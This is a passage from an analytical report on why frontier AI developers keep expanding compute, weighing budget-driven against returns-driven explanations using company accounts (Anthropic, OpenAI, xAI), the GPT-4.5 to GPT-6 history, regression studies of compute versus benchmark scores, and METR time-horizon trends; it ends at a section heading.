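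Carey's limits look too low for AI spending as a whole. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, the capital expenditures of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft came to 2.3% of US GDP over the first nine months of the year, more than twice the share that Carey allowed for the government. These sums pay for many experiments and for serving customers, not for a single training run. The end of the trend does not contradict Carey's forecast, which Carey described as an upper bound that growth might never reach. Carey got the date roughly right but did not identify the cause.

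A newer version of the argument applies to the companies' total compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 at 15–20%. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they double their share in about 2.5 years and use about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply. Continuing to quadruple their compute each year would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI data centers every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

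### What the companies spend

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of a frontier developer's budget. They became public in 2026 because the company was preparing for an IPO. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about 4x a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure and more than half of its operating expenses. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue for the same years.

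| Period | Anthropic's compute spending | Anthropic's revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $41 million | $10.56 |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | $386 million | about $6.30 |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion | $4.59 billion | $1.60 |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $16.29 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion | about $17 billion | $0.58 |

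In 2023, customers paid for less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, and investors covered the rest. The budget therefore came before the results, at least any visible in sales. Revenue then grew much faster than compute spending, so the ratio of compute spending to revenue fell. This might seem to count against the budget explanation, since the ratio would be steadier if the company spent money on compute as fast as it came in.

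The fall is little evidence of restraint, though. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* explains that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its 2026 compute reflects what it ordered in 2024 and 2025. When demand surged, the company couldn't add chips quickly enough, and it then ordered far more. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion six months later. It has since signed about $245 billion in new minimums, including leases. Results attracted a much larger budget here, as the two-way explanation predicts.

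OpenAI discloses less. The power capacity of its data centers rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts this to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, so computing power grew about 4x a year while electrical power grew about 3x. News organizations reported that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, and Brockman later testified that it would spend about three times as much in 2026.

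### What development compute buys

The final training runs that appear in charts of compute growth account for only a small part of these budgets. The shares reported earlier for MiniMax and Z.ai are based on spending that the companies published in the prospectuses for their Hong Kong stock listings in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on the technology news site The Information, which reported $3 billion for training models in 2024 and another $1 billion charge for research compute. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost of this compute over two years, so it estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute and $5 billion in total.

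To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided the training FLOP of each released model by the useful output of a chip-hour, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each year of spending to models released one quarter later, since developers pay for a model some months before release. The largest uncertainty is the training cost of Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is slightly too low because the spending total still includes research on video. Z.ai's spending total leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%.

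The rest of the money paid for basic research and for the experiments, artificial data and unreleased models mentioned earlier. Experiments reduce the risk of a large run, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure its method is right before spending heavily on one. OpenAI's researchers now use AI models heavily in their own work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month.

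OpenAI put about 90% of its compute into work other than training the named model. A company that bought compute mainly to impress outsiders would have reason to put more into the named model, because outsiders can estimate how much it used. The split is consistent with a search for better methods, but it doesn't show that the last billion dollars of experiments was worth the money. Researchers can always think of another experiment, and a research budget can grow to use all the available chips as easily as a training run can.

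Denain and Wu also tested whether companies behind the frontier spend less on experiments, as would be expected if they can learn what works from the leaders. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was probably an attempt at the next such generation. OpenAI had to train it across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists its price as 15 times that of the earlier GPT-4o per input token and ten times per output token. Many users found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

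A cheaper way to improve models had meanwhile appeared. Language models first learn from large amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and developers then refine them in post-training. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason made it at least as useful to triple the small amount as to triple the large one. Epoch AI illustrates the difference with round numbers:

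Without the new techniques: $200 million pretraining + $2 million post-training  
With them, at the same performance: $20 million pretraining + $2 million post-training

At the prices in the first line, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. The blogger gleech estimates that in 2025 an extra dollar of post-training was about 30 times as useful as an extra dollar of pretraining. A company weighing returns would shift spending to post-training, as OpenAI did. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, despite a smaller training run.

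OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but it lacked the time and the spare chips. Post-training needs many experiments and specially prepared data, and both take longer with a big model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more. Using around half the company's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", in You's words, because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

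This case fits the returns explanation, which predicts that spending moves to whatever kind of compute still yields gains. OpenAI broke a pattern of ever-larger runs in the product where outsiders were most likely to notice. The chip shortage weakens this evidence somewhat, since even a company devoted to scale would have struggled to do the larger run. The switch to better methods also changed only how OpenAI divided its budget for development compute. It doesn't show why that budget was still on course to nearly double in 2025.

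Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would return to larger training runs and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that Epoch expected it to soon match pretraining compute, at which point post-training would no longer be a way to improve models with comparatively little compute. Epoch also expected new data centers to relieve the chip shortage.

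The prediction was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model came from its largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Infobae puts the run at 90 to 120 days, well short of the nine-month limit. OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, but if each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieved 30–50% of that, the total would be between 0.6 and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than the 5 × 10²⁶ estimated for Grok 4. The true figure could be lower, because reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy.

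OpenAI's pretraining results improved when it returned to scaling. According to thezvi, the company's perplexity scores were nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artifact of the measurement. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects the next run to use 400,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang has a commercial interest in that forecast.

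### The risk of buying too little or too much

Revenue gives companies a reason to buy compute. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Anthropic told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at higher prices. Sacra identifies this purchase as the main reason Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third.

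A company that orders capacity before it knows the demand faces what economists call the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and received $16.29 billion from them, or $6.84 for each dollar. At that rate, a dollar of missing capacity costs $5.84 in lost profit, and a dollar of idle capacity costs $1. The best order covers demand with this probability:

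5.84/(5.84 + 1) = 0.85

The company should therefore buy enough chips to have, by its own estimate, an 85% chance of meeting demand. Subtracting sales commissions and marketing lowers the figure only to about 82%. When margins are this high, a company that weighs returns carefully will usually have spare chips, so idle capacity is poor evidence of carelessness.

The calculation assumes that the last dollar of capacity earns as much as the average one and that a mistake costs no more than the idle chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has disputed the second assumption. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* in early 2026, he imagined buying $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. This would happen if revenue grew 5x a year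 instead of 10x, or if the expected growth came a year late. He added that some competitors were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool" and had not worked through such risks.

The remark amounts to Amodei accusing rivals of behaving as the budget explanation describes, and he had an interest in making it. It's also harder to reconcile with what Anthropic did next. By October 2026 the company had signed contracts that Tom's Hardware adds up to roughly $800 billion. Five of the nine deals with stated amounts would have an average cost of about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice Anthropic's revenue at its second-quarter pace. In November, Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* quoted Amodei as calling compute the company's biggest business dilemma, because nobody knows how quickly the technology's progress will turn into economic value. Anthropic's revenue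 had more than tripled since the earlier interview, which may justify larger orders, but the orders still depend on growth that hasn't happened yet.

Customer demand explains only part of the spending. At most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 served paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. Compared with the first half of 2025, spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold, while spending on development rose about fivefold. Anthropic used most of its chips for development even though it lacked capacity for customers who would have paid several times what that capacity cost.

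Anthropic may expect future models to earn far more than the sales it gave up, which would make its research spending a rational investment that takes a long time to pay off. Or it may put research first because the company exists to build better models, and sales are a way to fund that. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh repeats an industry joke that the point of revenue is to persuade investors to fund bigger training runs. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its compute, so we can't tell from its accounts which explanation is right. The accounts do rule out a simpler returns explanation, that developers buy compute mainly to meet existing demand.

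Revenue is an imperfect measure of value too. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* mentions a short craze in early 2026 for "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as much AI as possible. Companies have since begun to watch their AI bills and set limits for their engineers. Some of the revenue behind this year's orders may therefore have come from customers who valued using AI for its own sake.

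### Rivals and investors

Competition can push spending above what any one company would choose. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as the one that matters most. It says only five companies can spend the billions needed for a leading model, and that three of them have had little success. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no developer had made AI safe enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that this is an odd statement from the head of research at the company releasing models fastest. One explanation is that each company would prefer a slower pace but won't slow down alone. The race is still compatible with the returns explanation, since the reward for leading may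 be very large. Competition also led OpenAI to choose a smaller training run for GPT-5.

xAI shows what can happen when a company has more chips than profitable uses for them. It built its Colossus data centers in Memphis very quickly, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, to Anthropic along with part of Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year. Building so much fits the budget explanation, but a company that simply expands to fill its resources would have kept the chips for larger runs of its own. Instead they went to a rival with more demand, as the returns explanation predicts where companies can trade compute. xAI was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, so it had not given up on scale.

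Investors have been less keen on scale than the budget explanation suggests. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after it spent heavily on compute, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. By autumn, investors also had doubts about the large technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital expenditures than their operations bring in, and need outside money to cover the difference. Alphabet, Google's parent, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter even as its cloud revenue rose sharply. A fund manager told Reuters that Alphabet's shares would probably stay under pressure until there was evidence that AI was helping its search business.

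Despite these doubts, the five largest spenders put $230 billion into capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. The budget explanation predicts that spending will keep rising while money is available. However, Understanding AI finds that AI revenue grew even faster than investment and considers the case for a bubble weaker than in 2025. The returns explanation predicts that spending will slow when returns fall, and judged by revenue, they had not fallen.

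Some investors profit directly from compute purchases. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to add up to $20 billion, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $114.5 billion with Google. A supplier that invests in its customer gets part of the money back as sales, whether or not the compute produces better models. This is the best-documented case of funders having a reason to reward scale itself. But the investments come to less than a third of what Anthropic has promised to spend with the two companies, so most of the money has to come from customers or from investors that don't sell chips.

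These contracts will also make it harder to see how developers respond to falling returns. Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 80% of the $518 billion in commitments listed in an early version of its filing. If returns fell in 2027, its compute spending would keep rising for years under contracts signed when returns were high, just as it would if the company ignored results. New orders would be a better guide than spending. Another would be whether Anthropic keeps its deal with SpaceXAI, the name xAI's parent now uses for its AI business. That deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

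## Statistical studies of how much performance the extra compute bought

Company accounts show what developers paid for compute, but not how much it improved their models. Researchers have estimated the improvement by comparing models that used different amounts of compute. The returns explanation holds only if the effect is large. The budget explanation could hold even if the effect is large, but a small effect, or one that shrinks as models grow, would support it.

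### A regression on 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected test scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. They then fitted this equation:

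ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + ε

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, and the left side is the log-odds of that score. A score can't exceed 100%, so a straight line fits the log-odds better than the score itself. C is training compute, mostly calculated as 6ND. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, such as published methods. The developer term is a company's constant advantage from its own techniques, the "secret sauce" of the title. The last term, ε, is the part of a model's score that its compute, date and developer don't predict.

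The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. For a model that scores 30%:

ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85  
−0.85 + 0.79 = −0.06  
New score: 1/(1 + e^0.06) = 0.49

Further tenfold increases eventually add less, because the score approaches its ceiling.

| Training compute | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 1x | 30% |
| 10x | 49% |
| 100x | 67% |
| 1,000x | 82% |
| 10,000x | 91% |

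The standard error is 0.19, which means that the first step could plausibly take the score anywhere from 39% to 58%.

Dividing any other effect by β converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, has an effect of 0.692 relative to the first, so shared progress let developers reach a given score with 7.5 times less compute than in early 2023 (10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5). Microsoft got about 61 times as much from each FLOP as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same company, after allowing for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

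Mertens and colleagues estimated how much each factor matters across the whole sample by adding the factors to the regression in every possible order and averaging the improvement in fit from each. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developers 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% is specific to individual models. Among ten major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

These percentages depend partly on the makeup of the sample. Most of the 809 entries are adaptations of 211 base models, and each adaptation has the same compute figure as its base. Compute can't explain any difference between two versions of one base model, so a sample with many adaptations makes compute look less important.

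### The frontier result

Compute matters much more for record scores. Mertens and colleagues compared the top-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%) and GPT-4.5 (84.6%). By their figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
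| Model-specific factors | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Based on these numbers, GPT-4.5 improved less than would be expected from its added compute alone, which is consistent with the disappointment among its users.

The study's best-known claim, that compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance, is less solid. It attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's total score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, but these shares depend on the baseline, meaning the amount of compute treated as zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A baseline of 10²² FLOP would lower them to 52% and 81%. The change in score between two models does not depend on a baseline, so it is a better guide.

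However, that change depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website lifearchitect.ai. That estimate, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's records. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the top model, and found that compute still contributed most. But their figure for DeepSeek V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a calculation with all 671 billion of its parameters, and its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% to DeepSeek V3's 73%. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold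 increase in compute, the extra compute would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8-point gain in log-odds. This correction is rough, because recounting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the coefficient.

The returns also look lower among larger models. β is 0.47 for the half of major developers' models that used the most compute, compared with 1.10 for the other half. At a β of 0.47, ten times the compute would raise a 30% score only to 41%. Compute probably contributed more than any other factor to GPT-4.5's record, but the 80–90% figure is too precise and probably too high.

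### Earlier evidence from chess to oil

Long before language models, other fields needed exponentially more compute to make steady gains. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) gathered decades of records from five of them.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
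| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The protein result rests on only five systems. Except for oil, the regressions also have no term for time, so their estimates for compute include the effect of any better algorithms that arrived in the same years. Better algorithms had a large effect in chess. A modern program running on a 1994 desktop processor would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, several years before a supercomputer beat him.

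Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations can't establish cause, so they rely instead on experiments within each field. The US weather agency, for example, can spend two hours computing a forecast that normally takes one, to test whether twice the computing power would improve it. The results help decide whether the agency gets money for a faster computer. This is a clear example of the returns explanation, because the agency gathers evidence of a benefit before it receives the budget.

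Thompson and colleagues also expected progress to slow if computing stopped getting cheaper, since each further gain of the same size would cost ten times as much as the last. Frontier AI developers have so far kept increasing their compute, even though most of the growth comes from extra spending. Either they value the gains more than weather agencies and chess programmers did, or they have weaker reasons to stop.

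### Compute as a share of research spending

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied published computer-vision research, which makes their results more relevant to ordinary groups. They estimated an idea production function, a formula economists use to relate the pace of discovery to what goes into it:

g = A^(θ−1) × S^γ × C^β

In this formula, g is a paper's improvement over its field's baseline models, A is existing knowledge, S is the researchers' skill and C is compute. The exponent β is separate from the one in the regression above. The study measured skill with a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal rankings from the authors' records.

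They then fitted the formula to 136 results in image classification and object detection. The estimates of β ranged from 0.145 to 0.176, and those of γ from 0.278 to 0.298. With the same researchers and existing knowledge, ten times the compute goes with a 40–50% larger improvement. Under the assumptions of the model, a laboratory that spends its money as well as possible gives compute this share of the total:

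β/(β + γ) = 0.145/(0.145 + 0.278) = 0.34

The share ranges from 29% to 44% across all versions of the analysis. Equipment accounts for less than 20% of research spending in most US science and engineering fields. Heavy spending on compute can therefore be a sensible response to what works in deep learning, even for groups far from the frontier.

The formula gives the best way to divide a budget, but not how large the budget should be. It also defines progress as a better benchmark score. If reviewers and funders reward benchmark records for their own sake, a group can follow the formula and still buy compute mainly because of those incentives.

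Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out papers that didn't report enough detail to estimate compute. They suspect that the remaining papers used more compute, and used it better, than the field as a whole, which would make the returns look too high. They expect this bias to be small, partly because the amounts of compute in their data vary more than 10,000-fold, far more than the efficiency with which researchers use it. Their figures cover only the final training run, and the random error from omitting earlier trials would make the returns look too low.

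### Longer tasks and faster progress

Test scores are hard to connect to useful work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this time doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argued that this growth is proportional to growth in compute. Their model has two parts:

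Task length = F(A × C)  
Growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

A is the efficiency of the methods, C is training compute, and F converts effective compute into task length. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β, which is different from the two earlier quantities with that name, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Since task length and compute both grew at constant rates, F must be a power law, and the growth rate of task length must be a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. If compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, task length would grow 1.8x a year instead of 3.3x.

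This conclusion depends on the assumption that better methods come only from experimental compute, so any advance that a researcher makes by thinking harder counts as a return to compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut task growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They still assumed that compute helps produce new methods, but two quantities that both grow exponentially will be correlated whether or not one causes the other.

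Their more direct evidence comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ greatly in compute but hardly at all in training methods. A single slope relating compute to task length explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data raised this to 95%. At this slope, a model with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times longer. The gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models, and two families are too few to establish a general rule.

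Progress has since become faster. A post on LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, calculated in early 2026 that task length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's capability index shows a similar change. The index combines many benchmarks on an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Frontier training compute kept growing 5x a year throughout:

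Reasoning models: 14/log₁₀(5) = 20 points per tenfold increase in compute  
Other models: 6/log₁₀(5) = 9 points per tenfold increase in compute

A steady rise in training compute can't by itself explain faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The timing doesn't quite fit that explanation, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, put the start earlier, in February or March, and pointed out that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend.

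Reasoning models also use more compute at inference, which training figures don't count. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that extended reasoning makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as much text. Part of the faster progress therefore comes from inference compute, so the nine and twenty points above can't be read as the value of a bigger training run.

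### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and performance is much looser than the bitter lesson implies. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years. Over the same period, more and more large models scored below the best small one.

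Hooker attributes gains to better data and to techniques that add little training compute, such as teaching models to follow instructions or letting them use tools. Another argument is that networks learn common patterns early, and that making them bigger helps mostly on rare examples. A developer may therefore pay for a huge increase in size so that the model can learn the small part of the data that remains.

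Hooker writes that scale has brought persuasive gains overall, but suggests that companies might favor it beyond its merits because a bigger model fits easily into quarterly planning and is less risky to propose than an untested technique. A manager who chooses scale for these reasons is responding to incentives inside the company, as the budget explanation predicts, even if the bigger model turns out better.

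Varoquaux and colleagues plotted performance against model size or running time to find where scale stops helping. They covered six kinds of task, including outlining organs in medical scans, finding objects in photographs and understanding text. On many of them, performance leveled off. A model that needs 1 GB of memory did well on the medical scans, and one that needs 0.7 GB did well at finding objects, while understanding text could take more than 20 GB. They also cite a study in which simple statistical models predicted the outcome of epilepsy surgery as well as deep learning did.

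The plots' horizontal axis shows memory or time rather than training compute, and for several tasks the memory figure is the number of parameters multiplied by two bytes. A small model trained on a great deal of text appears on the left of such a chart even if its training used more compute than a larger model's. The curves also follow the 75th percentile of models at each size rather than the best model.

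A score with a maximum has to level off as it nears that maximum, so a flattening curve is compatible with constant returns on a log-odds scale. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the fourth adds only half as many points to the score as the first. The flattening still matters to a buyer such as a hospital, which may have no use for the last few points.

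### New records and fixed scores

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different goals. Setting a new record requires surpassing every existing model, while a developer matching an old score can use everything the field has learned since. Mertens and colleagues measured both and found that compute for the top model rose about 5,000-fold, while the compute major developers needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. When smaller developers were included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, which tracked several levels of capability, estimated catch-up progress at about 44-fold a year in one version of its analysis.

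Hooker's example of Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B can be tested against the regression. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion:

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP  
Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The gap in compute is therefore only about fivefold, which should give Falcon an advantage of 0.57 in log-odds. But Falcon came out in September 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, and the regression puts the shared progress between those periods at 0.70. The regression would therefore predict a narrow win for Llama 3, the smaller model, even if Meta had no special techniques. Hooker's case fits the same data that show large returns to compute.

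Some of the compute savings are also smaller than they appear. The model that reached the 15% level with 10^21.4 FLOP was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on about 94 billion tokens. The FLOP figure matches the retraining alone and leaves out the compute used to train the original model. Other small models were trained on text generated by larger ones. Developers could not have made these small models with so little compute if no one had trained the larger ones first.

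The distinction between record scores and fixed scores suggests that the returns explanation fits frontier companies better than ordinary groups. A company that sells the most capable model needs to beat the latest record. A university group testing an idea could often use a fixed level of performance, which takes less compute every year. If the group's compute use keeps rising, something else must explain it, such as harder research questions or reviewers who expect comparisons with newer models. The distinction doesn't answer every objection, however. If simple models match deep learning on medical records, extra compute just doesn't help much on that task, regardless of whether the target score is old or new.

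### Why the regressions can't settle the cause

Developers don't assign compute at random. They try many methods in small experiments and save the biggest runs for the ones that worked, so models with more compute also tend to have better methods. Suppose ten times the compute really adds 0.50 to the log-odds, and models with ten times the compute also have methods worth another 0.29. A regression that can't observe the methods would report:

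0.50 + 0.29 = 0.79

These numbers are invented, but they show that the published coefficient could overstate the return considerably. The developer term removes only constant differences between companies, so it can't correct for a company that gives its best method the most chips. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by comparing methods at equal compute.

Differences in data create a similar bias. A company that can afford a larger run can usually afford better text and more people to rate a model's answers, work that Varoquaux and colleagues say is too expensive for average research laboratories and startups. The regression attributes the benefit to compute unless the advantage is constant across all of a company's models. Larger training sets are also more likely to contain the test questions, which would raise scores without making the model more capable.

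The two-way explanation implies that a regression can also overstate the return to compute. If a good model attracts money for a bigger run, the next model has both more compute and a team that has already shown it can build good models. The regression would attribute to compute any of the team's ability that the developer term misses. Errors in the compute estimates probably bias the result downward, as they do in computer vision, so the net bias is unknown.

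An average over many models may also be a poor guide for a single decision. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on whether small models predict how larger ones will perform on particular tasks. They found predictable scaling only 39% of the time, and small changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern. A company can have good reason to expect a larger model to be better overall without knowing whether it will improve at the tasks its customers pay for.

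Even an unbiased coefficient would not account for the price of the extra compute. Weather forecasting as a whole is worth an estimated $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, but nobody has a comparable figure for a point on MMLU-Pro. At constant chip prices, raising the score from 82% to 91% costs ten times as much as training the 82% model did. The developer also has little time to recover that money. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of using a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

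## Experiments that compare methods at equal compute

Developers tend to give their best methods the most compute, so records of finished models can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the compute. An experiment can separate them by giving both methods the same compute. Suppose a group's new method scores 84 on a test where the old one scored 82. The method may be better, or the group may have trained a larger model, trained it for longer, or tried more settings before picking the best result. The group can check by retraining the old method with as much compute as the new one used. The gain came from the new method if the old one still scores 82, and from the extra compute if the old one also reaches 84.

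Researchers express such results as a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match the old method's performance with compute C. If the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 4. Earlier work mostly treated the gain as a fixed number. For example, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reported that the Transformer surpassed an older translation system with 61 times less training compute. Letting the gain vary with C considerably changes the account of the field's history.

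Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In that paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used records of 231 models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 22,000-fold gain in total. Their estimate doesn't identify the inventions responsible.

### Removing one improvement at a time

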